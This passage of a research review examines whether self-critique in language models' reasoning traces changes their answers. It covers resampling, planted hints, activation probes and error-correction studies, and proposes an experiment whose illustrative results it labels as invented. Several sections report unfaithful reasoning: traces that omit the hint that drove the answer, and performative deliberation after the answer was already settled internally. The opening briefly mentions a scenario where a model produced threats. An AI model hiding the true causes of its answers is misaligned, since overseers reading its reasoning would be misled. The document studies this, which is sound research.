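The result depends on where the replacement sentence comes from. In the same scenario and a related one, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, questioned the plan, or raised ethical objections. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other traces hardly changed the outcome, but ones with the same meaning selected from the model's own continuations at that point had larger effects, and some eliminated the threats altogether. So a handwritten objection can make dissent seem less influential than it is, because it doesn't fit the model's own reasoning.

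*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports the same difficulty with useful information. When the researchers ended a partial trace with a hint, the model often stopped reasoning immediately. At other times it began the next paragraph with "Wait", "But" or "Actually", discarded the hint and returned to its earlier line of thought. An objection in a trace can therefore defend the model's first idea as well as challenge it, and a tally of words such as "wait" would count both as disagreement.

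*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tested the effect of forcing a model to write "Wait" after it has answered. In some cases the chance of a correct answer rose from below 0.05 to nearly 1.0 within a few rounds. In others it fell or stayed the same. The model could write up to 1,000 tokens of further reasoning after each "Wait", so these changes include the effect of that reasoning as well as of the word itself. Each estimate comes from only 20 continuations. A score of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate above 10%, so some of the improvements may have started from a higher rate than the figures suggest.

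### Checks that find nothing wrong

A critique can have no effect in one trace and still be worth making. If the model checks a correct calculation and confirms it, the answer stays the same, but the check might have caught a mistake. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, allow for this by testing each step twice. They make small random changes to the numbers in the step, force an answer, and measure how much the probability of the original answer drops. They do this once with the earlier text intact, which gives N, and once after also changing the numbers in all the earlier steps, which gives S. The "True-Thinking Score" is

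½(|N| + |S|).

Suppose the train model adds up the hours a second time to check them. When the earlier text is intact, corrupting this check lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.94, so N = 0.01. When the earlier numbers are corrupted, the right answer has a probability of 0.60 if the check is sound and 0.10 if it is corrupted too, so S = 0.50. The score is 0.255. Judged by N alone, the check would have seemed to have no real influence on the answer.

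Even by this more generous standard, many steps had almost no influence. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps in traces from Kimi-K2.6, one of the largest open models, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these "decorative" steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's traces, the model kept most of its accuracy.

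In some of the decorative self-checks, the trace still contained a correct check after the experimenters had corrupted the earlier steps, but the model did not use it and gave a wrong answer. When Zhao and colleagues altered the model's internal activity so that it engaged more with the check, the model recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. This matters for unshared information because a model can write down a fact and still not use it in its answer, whether or not an objection introduced the fact.

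As a test of dissent, the score can miss an objection whose benefit comes later, because it relies on forced answers. It also works by changing numbers, so it is better suited to a critique that states a result than to one that only expresses doubt, such as "Wait, that can't be right," which contains no numbers.

### Planting a hint

The third test checks whether the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. An experimenter asks a model a question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the experimenter looks for a mention of the hint in the trace. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

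Suppose the prompt about the night train adds that a railway expert believes the journey takes seven and a half hours. A trace might first reach six and a half, then contain the objection that the clock change surely doesn't affect a train, and end with seven and a half without mentioning the expert. The hint test would show that this written self-critique explains the final answer at most in part.

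Reasoning models mention hints more often than other models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Young tested 12 reasoning models, most with public weights, on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, well above the 59% that Chua and Evans found, but the two studies used different hints and judges.

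The measured rate depends heavily on the method of judging. In Young's study, the overall rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and 82.6% with a procedure that first searched for telltale phrases. For hints that cited a Stanford professor, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. Nearly all those traces seem to have mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the professor's view as a reason for the answer. A trace could even disagree with the professor and still give the professor's answer.

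Hints about the model's own past were acknowledged least often. When the prompt included a claim that the model had chosen a certain answer in a previous conversation, and the model switched to that answer, the hint was acknowledged in only 35.5% of traces. The switch resembles the attachment to a first answer discussed earlier, which suggests that a trace may not reveal such an attachment even when it determines the answer.

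Some of the apparent omissions may not be real, because Young ran each version of a question once and a model's answer can change by chance between runs. If a model switched to the hinted option by chance, the hint did not influence it and its trace omitted nothing. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling each question 200 to 500 times with and without the hint. They still found that hints shifted the answers, even when the prompt attributed the hint to the user's dog or to a predictor that was never right. They did not measure how often the hint was mentioned in the traces.

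### Omitted causes and working critiques

A reasoning trace that omits one cause of the answer can still contain steps that influence it. Macar and colleagues showed this with 40 questions on which a professor's hint raised the chance of a wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the trace, and let the model continue.

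The model reached the hinted answer more often when more of the trace was kept, even though the hint had been removed, so the written sentences carried the hint's influence. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible, as if the hint had slightly biased many choices about which facts to recall and which ideas to pursue. A critique in such a trace could have a large E even if the trace doesn't reveal where the bias came from.

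Hints also reduced dissent. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint than in those without one. Du and colleagues found a related change when they asked Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, to judge 100 moral disputes. Without a cue, 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. With a cue that favoured one side, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. Because hints work partly by preventing objections, an experimenter who looks only at the objections in a trace will miss this effect.

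Using a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of thinking traces but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and none of its answers.

### Reading the likely answer from activations

In the fourth test, an experimenter leaves the trace unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's eventual answer from its internal activations. Running the probe at each step shows how the predicted probability of that answer changes across the trace. If the probability jumps at a critique, the critique coincided with a change inside the model. If it was already high and steady, the critique probably came too late to matter.

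Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained such probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and compared them with forced answers and with another model that read only the text. In one example, a history question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% probability to the final answer from the start, yet the model wrote in its trace that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times.

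In a second example, a correction coincided with a real shift. The question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The model first leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the trace brought up the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. The question had specified the version, so the reasoning seems to have neglected a detail of the prompt and then used it. This is a single case selected by the researchers, but it is close to what surfacing unshared information should look like in one trace.

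The wider results are less clear. The paper's abstract says that backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. But in DeepSeek-R1's traces on academic questions, they appeared at a rate of 0.020 per step when the probe had been at least 90% confident throughout, and 0.045 per step otherwise. The confident traces made up 215 of 522. If all the traces were equally long, the confident ones would contain about a quarter of these moments:

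(215 × 0.020)/(215 × 0.020 + 307 × 0.045) ≈ 0.24.

Confident traces may well be shorter, which would lower the share. But a twofold difference in rates is far from "almost exclusively", and objections appeared in traces where the answer seemed settled from the first step.

The timing was inconsistent too. On academic questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote reconsiderations about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe as at other times, which suggests that the text followed the change. On harder science questions, this pattern disappeared. In GPT-OSS-120B, the written turns seemed to come before the shifts. The results also changed when Boppana and colleagues used a different window or shift threshold. Their data therefore can't show whether critiques generally cause changes of mind or describe them.

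### Answers a model holds but does not use

A probe may detect an answer that the model doesn't yet rely on. In the smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the probe became more accurate along the trace while forced answers stayed about the same. The activations therefore seem to have contained answers that the models would not yet have given. If so, a critique could come after the probe has found the answer and still help the model use it.

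Batra and colleagues also found that information can be readable from a model's activations but have little effect on its answer. From Qwen's activations, they could tell fairly well whether the prompt described another agent as a professor or as an ordinary member of the public, but changing that description hardly affected Qwen's answer. Describing the agent's track record as strong instead of poor had about seven times as much influence.

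Forced answers provide a partial check on this problem because they show what the model would answer if it had to stop. For the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on academic questions, both forced answers and probes indicated that the final answer was often available near the beginning of the reasoning. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence, and using the probe's prediction as the answer, kept 97% of the original accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. Most of the text after that point, including any objections in it, seems to have made little difference to accuracy.

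### Easy and hard questions

A critique can change little if the model already has the answer before it starts reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found that the gap between the model's internal answer and its written reasoning was much larger on academic questions, which mostly require recall, than on graduate-level science questions. They measured this gap as the difference in how the probe's and the text reader's accuracy changed along the trace, with zero meaning that the two rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the academic questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a gap remained on the harder questions.

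Du and colleagues found an effect in the same direction using resampling. Almost every solution to the hardest competition problems contained at least one consequential step, while fewer solutions to easy mathematics problems did. Thinking also seemed to help Qwen3-1.7B, but in an unexpected way. Most of the extra successes came from problems the model was already on course to solve, and few came from recoveries in the middle of a trace. With thinking on, the share of responses likely to be correct from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%.

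Jia and Mu planted an error in a correct solution, let the model continue, and counted how often the error spread to the final answer. The table also gives each model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| Academic subjects | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
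| Hard reasoning tasks | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Errors spread more often on questions that a model found harder, and the kind of error mattered much less. Gemma, for example, followed 3.9% of false numbers in school mathematics but 64.5% in long arithmetic problems. The DeepSeek model also fits this pattern, although Jia and Mu treat it as an exception because errors spread less on academic questions than in school mathematics. It was also more accurate on the academic questions. It differs from the other models mainly in its very low rates, perhaps partly because Jia and Mu planted the errors after its thinking section, when it may already have worked out the answer.

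On school mathematics, Jia and Mu classified 94.5% of Gemma's continuations as silently returning to the right reasoning after the planted error and only 1.6% as pointing out the mistake. The split between these categories depends heavily on the judge's instructions, but Gemma could clearly correct the error without openly objecting to it.

These studies make it likely that reasoning steps in general are more often performative on easy tasks, but they provide less evidence about critiques in particular. Kim and colleagues found fewer conflicts on easier problems, and Boppana and colleagues found fewer reconsiderations when the model was confident, so easy traces probably contain fewer objections in total. A larger share of those objections may be performative, but none of these studies replaced the critiques on easy and hard questions and compared the effects.

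The effect of model size is also unsettled. On the same academic questions, Boppana and colleagues could read the answer earlier in larger models, which suggests that reasoning becomes more performative as models improve. Zhao and colleagues found fewer decorative steps in larger models on mathematics problems. The studies used different tasks and measures, and a larger model may both have more answers available before it reasons and make better use of the steps it needs. Testing this on the strongest closed models would require their full traces or weights, which outside researchers usually lack.

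## Tests of whether self-critique finds and fixes errors

Error-correction tests are stricter than measurements of a critique's effect because they also show whether the critique improved the answer. The experimenter knows the right answer, and sometimes where the mistake is, so they can check whether the objection identifies the mistake and whether the new answer is better than the old one. In the train example, the remark about the clocks passes both checks.

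Self-critical wording alone does not show that a model has found or fixed an error. Boggia (2026) notes in *Artificial Epanorthosis* that Quintilian, the Roman teacher of rhetoric, described feigned second thoughts as a way for speakers to seem less calculating to a judge.

Much of the doubt about models' self-critique goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023). They studied "intrinsic" self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. Models struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes became less accurate. The paper predates the release of models trained to write long reasoning traces, so part of the question now is what that training has changed.

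### Repairs minus damage

Net correction is the number of answers that self-critique changes from wrong to right minus the number it changes from right to wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then criticises its own answers, fixing 6 of the 20 wrong ones and spoiling 5 of the 80 right ones. Someone reading the traces would see 11 answers change between right and wrong, but the net correction is only 6 − 5 = 1, which leaves the model with 81 right answers. Even that gain could easily be luck, because if each of the 11 changes were equally likely to go either way, net correction would typically be about √11, or 3.3, away from zero.

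Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this in rates. Let A be the accuracy before revision, r the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − A)r − Ah.

In the example, r is 6/20 and h is 5/80, so the change is 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.01. An accurate model has few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil, so it can lose accuracy even if it repairs a much larger share of its errors than it spoils of its right answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, first solved 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. It then repaired 27 of its 99 errors (27%) and spoiled 31 of its right answers (2.5%), a net loss of four. About half of its first traces had reached a length limit, so the result may not hold for reasoning that finishes on its own.

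Accuracy fell after revision in 39 of the 82 combinations of open models and tasks that Zhang tested. On reading-comprehension questions, more forceful instructions to switch answers increased changes from right to wrong more than changes from wrong to right. Some of the large gains are also hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on school mathematics, but only 17.4% of its first answers were correct. The same model scored 55.3% on school mathematics in Jia and Mu's tests, so something other than its reasoning may have lowered its first score in Zhang's.

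d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, forced a small model to reconsider by adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Over 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems, the model repaired 50,574 answers and spoiled 23,500, and its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. That looks like a talent for correction, but the model repaired about 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of its right ones. It gained because it had twice as many wrong answers to begin with. With the same two rates, a model that started at 80% would lose almost 14 points. On cryptic crosswords, repairs and damage nearly cancelled out, at 5,380 and 5,004.

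They also looked for spontaneous changes of strategy inside traces and found them in about 6%. In the small model, traces with such a change were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others. This comparison is misleading because most of the changes came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. When traces on the same mathematics problem were compared, which is fairer, accuracy was still about 8 percentage points lower in those that changed strategy. On crosswords there was no reliable difference. As with Kim and colleagues' counts of conflict, these figures don't show that the change itself lowers accuracy.

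### What follows the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured corrections in ordinary reasoning traces. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model went through each trace line by line and marked every candidate answer, and a program compared the candidates with the answer key. Human reviewers checked 426 of these markings and judged 94% correct.

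Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The rest changed a right answer to a wrong one or replaced one wrong answer with another. Text after the first candidate made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, so over whole traces more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

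The 2% figure understates the value of reflection because most first answers were already right. In a later experiment, Qwen3-8B averaged 80.9% accuracy when stopped at its first candidate answer and 84.7% when allowed to continue. Continuing therefore removed 3.8 of the 19.1 points of error, or about a fifth. The true share may be lower, since the program that detected candidate answers could have stopped some traces too soon.

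The method also misses objections that a model raises before its first candidate answer. If a model remembers the clock change before stating a journey time, Kang and colleagues would record a correct first answer and no correction. On harder problems, the first candidate came later in the trace, which leaves more room for uncounted objections. The results are therefore good evidence that models rarely overturn an answer they have already stated, but they don't show how often an objection corrects an error before that point.

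Reflection did make a difference in training. Kang and colleagues cut successful traces after each candidate answer, from the first to the sixth, and trained two small models on each version with the same number of tokens. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest version than on the shortest, although the longest covered only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with many reflections exposes the model to several routes to the same solution, which helps it choose a good one the next time.

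These traces could teach the model little about correction, because the researchers had kept only those that gave the right answer more than six times. They therefore ran another experiment, varying the share of training traces with a successful correction from none to all. The share made no clear difference, and after training, a wrong candidate answer led to a right one only 4–6% of the time. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models, adding 4.6 and 7.7 points to the accuracy of first answers but only 0.3 and 0.1 points through reflection. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that thinking mainly helped a small model start on a successful path.

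### Planting an error

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in models' solutions in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, because natural mistakes are hard to find and study. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model introduced an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong operation, and the first model continued as if it had written everything itself. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems.

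| Model | No planted error | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 are the two reasoning models. Size probably matters as well, but QwQ did better than two ordinary models more than twice its size. But when the opening came from a different model, QwQ recovered only 24.0% of the time, perhaps because the unfamiliar style did not prompt its usual self-checking. DeepSeek-R1 still recovered 87.0% of the time.

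In one of the published corrections, an objection brings a neglected fact from the prompt back into the reasoning. A worker's overtime pay in the problem is 1.2 times her usual rate, but the experimenters planted an error that changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that "the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate" and used the right figure. The contradiction may have been unusually easy to spot because it was planted.

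Reasoning models can also correct an error silently, as Gemma did in Jia and Mu's tests. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the traces of four reasoning models. On school mathematics, three smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 openly corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55–78% of cases, the trace ended with a wrong conclusion but the model then gave the right answer. This still happened when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not simply solving the problem again. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected 43% of the errors.

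### The same error as someone else's

A model may miss an error because it doesn't know better, or because it fails to use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by showing models the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a false claim, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The "blind spot" is

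1 − (accuracy with its own error)/(accuracy with the user's error).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message but only 20% of the time when the error is in its own text, its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 0.645. The models usually had the knowledge they needed but did not apply it to their own text. Authorship may not fully explain the gap, because the model also gets to begin a fresh reply when the error is in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these two effects.

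Adding the word "Wait" after the model's own error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's without the added word. Since "Wait" contains no information about the error, this is strong evidence that an objection with no content can lead a model to use knowledge it already has. However, every item in the test began with an error, so the test cannot measure how often the same word would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

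Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot, meaning that some corrected their own errors slightly better than errors from other sources. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example contains 30 in one set of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

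This can be consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that corrective traces taught nothing extra, because all of their training sets consisted of long, reflective traces, whereas Tsui's model started with hardly any habit of rechecking. Training on long, reflective traces may teach a model to recheck its work without making it much better at finding its real mistakes. If so, reasoning training has removed one part of the problem that Huang and colleagues described, the failure to check at all, but not the harder part of finding the mistakes.

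### Why natural errors are harder

In Phan and colleagues' data, models recovered from their own errors far less often than from planted ones. In traces without a planted error, models reached a wrong conclusion and then gave a right answer at most 1.9% of the time. That percentage is out of all such traces, including the many that were right. Among only those with a wrong conclusion, models recovered 0% to 11% of the time. Tsui similarly found that models caught only 4.3–10.8% of the errors they had made and left uncorrected when those errors were presented as the user's.

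Selection accounts for some of the gap. Suppose a model makes 100 careless slips and 20 deeper mistakes, and any check catches 90% of the slips and 5% of the deeper mistakes. After one check, 10 slips and 19 deeper mistakes remain. If researchers plant new slips, the model will catch 90% of them, but if they ask it to re-examine the 29 remaining errors, it will catch about 10, or a third.

Natural errors can also undermine the check. In the train example, subtracting the times again will expose the error if someone has changed "seven and a half hours" to "nine and a half", but will repeat the error if the model has forgotten the clock change. A planted error is usually one the model would not have made, so the model can probably produce the correct version.

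Models can fail to fix an error even after it has been detected. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four models without reasoning training solved fewer than 40% of the problems when the researchers showed them where the error was. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Yuan, Su and colleagues could predict from a model's activations whether a reasoning trace was wrong, although the model expressed almost as much confidence in wrong traces as in right ones. Their attempts to correct the reasoning with this signal failed.

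### Answers that a model can check

Self-correction works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles that required setting variables to true or false to satisfy a long formula. A model can check a solution by going through the formula clause by clause. After one revision, Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

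When revising, Mistral changed only about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. If it had started over with its original accuracy, it would have gotten about 65% of them wrong, so it must have used its first answer rather than just trying again. The prompt in this task contains all the evidence needed to reject a wrong answer, and Mistral uses that evidence when it revises.

The results were much weaker on multiple-choice reasoning questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all its answers but changed another 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. On difficult expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 1.3 points.

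Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are not reasoning models. The models reviewed their own answers up to ten times, and the effects were equally small.

| Questions | GPT-4o before and after | GPT-4o-mini before and after |
|---|---|---|
| US licensing exams | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| Spanish specialist exams | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
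| Biomedical research | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

The drop in the second row amounts to two questions out of 244. GPT-4o's approval rate is more informative. On each set, the model accepted more than 85% of its first answers without revision. It answered only 70.8% of the biomedical questions correctly at first, so it must have approved wrong answers to at least 14% of them, or nearly half of its errors. More rounds of review can't fix an error the model has already approved.

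People improved more than models when asked to reconsider their answers to 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026). The average person's accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while the five main models' accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most of the five, but it was already right 94.8% of the time and had little room to improve.

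A lack of outside information limits self-correction but doesn't explain all of its failures. Tao and colleagues argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty by revising without new information. But the people improved without receiving any, and the logic puzzles show that a model can gain from re-examining information it already has.

### Noticing a conflict and keeping the answer

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, compared first and final answers within the traces of 11 more recent models. The models solved rebus puzzles, in which pictures, characters and their positions spell out a word or phrase. Accuracy rose between the first and final answers for all 11 models, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max started with 50.0% of its answers right, then corrected 22.8% of its wrong answers and changed 5.9% of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy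 by 8.4 points. Some recent models can thus make useful corrections on their own, at least on puzzles that lend themselves to reinterpretation.

Depending on the model, between 33% and 67% of the traces that pointed out a conflict still contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also dropped better interpretations after finding them. Doubao 2.1 Pro reached 1,084 interpretations that improved on its current one but failed to keep 653 of them. The human groups that Alsobay and colleagues studied made a similar mistake when they mentioned enough facts to favour the right city but chose another.

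Seeing their earlier reasoning seems to make models more likely to keep their first answer. The researchers took cases where two Qwen models had noticed a conflict but still had a wrong candidate answer, and let them continue with or without their previous reasoning. In both conditions, the models had a summary of the evidence and the conflict. Without the reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer in 25% of cases instead of 57%, and Qwen 3.8 Max in 9% instead of 48%. But the share of right answers rose only from 10% to 18% for Plus and from 11% to 16% for Max. The models mostly switched to another wrong answer, so keeping the first answer was only part of the problem.

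In another test, with 100 puzzles, the researchers helped the models more by describing relevant details of the picture in words. Accuracy rose by 14 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, 10 for Qwen 3.8 Max and 16 for Claude Opus 4.8. The details were already in the picture, like unshared information in a prompt, but the models had evidently not made full use of them in their own reasoning. It is unclear whether the models had overlooked these details or could not make them out.

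### Evidence from outside

Outside evidence can supply facts a model lacks, such as a delay to the night train. Feedback can also reveal errors in answers the model would have approved. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared how models revised faulty responses with and without a user's comment. The comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

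Programming offers especially clear feedback because a computer can run the code. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models received error messages and details of failed tests for 32 problems that models had often got wrong. All four did better than they had with a single attempt, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, improved most consistently. Repeated attempts alone would probably have produced some of this gain.

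*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) gave small code models placebo feedback to try to isolate the value of the feedback's content. Facts obtained by running the code led to better repairs than feedback that merely included the code. But the latter did harm, so the facts look more helpful than they would against a neutral baseline. The paper also distinguishes a critique that the model only asserts from a counterexample, which comes from a procedure outside the model. A counterexample identifies an input on which the program fails, which gives the model a specific failure to fix.

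Outside feedback is useful only if it is accurate, and even accurate feedback can fail. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged correct work, across six kinds of task, when someone told them it was faulty. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) examines models that keep producing text that breaks the stated constraints, even after receiving exact feedback.

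## A combined test for information added by internal dissent

No published study appears to have given a hidden-profile task to the voices within a single reasoning trace. The closest studies cover parts of the question. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* reports that having one model simulate several personas helped GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama-2-13B. Its tasks were not hidden profiles. *PACE* gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 hidden-profile tasks in two forms. A single agent that read all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Five agents that each read part of the evidence and then debated chose correctly 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. *PACE* did not examine disagreement within the single agent's reasoning.

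The experiment described here is therefore a proposal, and the results used to illustrate it are invented.

### Tasks and conditions

The experiment needs 200 tasks like the village evacuation, in a form that suits both a single model and a group. The messages produced by forced disclosure can be used for both. Li and colleagues made four agents put everything they knew into their first messages, so each shared fact appeared four times and each private fact once. The single model's prompt can be those messages with the agents' names removed. The model then has the same information as the agents, with the shared facts repeated and each decisive fact stated once. The names are removed because Imel and colleagues found that models favoured facts with more names attached.

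| Condition | Procedure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A. Monologue | One model reads everything and reasons in one voice, at the same length as B | Shows what reasoning achieves without dissent |
| B. Voices | The same model reads the same prompt and reasons as several voices that may object to one another | Shows what dissent achieves |
| C. Edited voices | Neutral text of equal length replaces the objections in B's traces, and the model writes the rest again | Shows whether the objections made the difference |
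| D. Separate agents | Four agents hold split facts, must disclose them all, and then vote | Shows what happens when every fact is certain to come up |

The monologue is hard to produce because reasoning models tend to generate objections to their own reasoning by default. One solution is to train one copy of the test model on dialogues and another on monologues, as Kim and colleagues did with small models, then count objections to confirm that the monologues contain few. The instructions for the voices must not hint at the answer. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) warns that reported gains from self-correction often come from answers leaking through the critique prompt.

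For the edited voices, the experimenter replaces each objection as it appears and lets the model continue from there, until the trace ends. Some objections will contain a decisive fact, such as "But the river is just below the bridge", so replacing them removes both the disagreement and the fact. A further edit should therefore drop the disagreement but keep the fact, leaving "The river is just below the bridge." If accuracy falls when the whole objection is replaced but not when only the disagreement is removed, accuracy depended on the fact rather than the disagreement.

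A useful fifth condition would instruct a single model to list every fact before deciding, as a simple counterpart to the separate agents. If listing works as well as the voices, dissent may surface facts but is not needed to do so.

Existing tasks are probably too easy. HiddenBench's screening favours tasks that a model can solve when it has all the facts, and in *PACE* a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved all 50 tasks it was given in full. Dissent cannot improve the accuracy of a model that is already right every time. The model should solve the new tasks when it sees only the decisive facts, but often fail when those facts are buried in a long prompt. Tasks should be selected using the model's short direct answers, because selecting tasks on which the monologue failed would bias the comparison towards the voices. Even at HiddenBench's pass rate of 57 in 200, producing 200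 tasks would take about 700 candidates, and the stricter rule would probably require more.

### What each measure catches

*The share of decisive facts mentioned* shows whether information reached the trace. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) uses a similar measure for medical diagnosis. If R is the set of reasons in a published case report and T the set in the model's trace, the score for that case is

|R ∩ T| / |R|.

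A trace that mentions three of the four decisive evacuation facts would score 0.75. An average of 0.75 could mean that every trace lacks one fact, or that three quarters of the traces mention all four and the rest mention none. The difference matters because Li and colleagues' instructions for generating tasks require that removing any one hidden fact leaves the right answer uncertain. The share of traces that mention every decisive fact should therefore appear beside the average, although neither figure shows whether the model used the facts.

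Checking whether an objection was the first to mention a fact links the information to the dissent, which a total count cannot do. But the fact might have come up a sentence later anyway. Bogdan and colleagues' method can test this by comparing how often a later sentence appears when an earlier one is present and when the model has replaced it. If the height of the river comes up in 70% of continuations after "Is the bridge safe?" and in 40% after a neutral sentence, the question raised the chance of the fact being mentioned by 30 percentage points.

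The position of the first mention also matters. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports that final answers draw mainly on a trace's conclusion, and that evidence helps most when it arrives before the model writes that conclusion. An objection that mentions the river after the model has concluded in favor of West City may come too late to change the answer.

*Accuracy* measures whether the whole process ends in the right answer, but it also counts lucky guesses. With three options, random guessing would be right a third of the time. *Net correction*, or repairs minus damage, can show that voices help on some tasks and hurt on others while accuracy stays the same. It misses objections that steer the model toward the right answer before it states any answer, but the first-mention measure can detect these.

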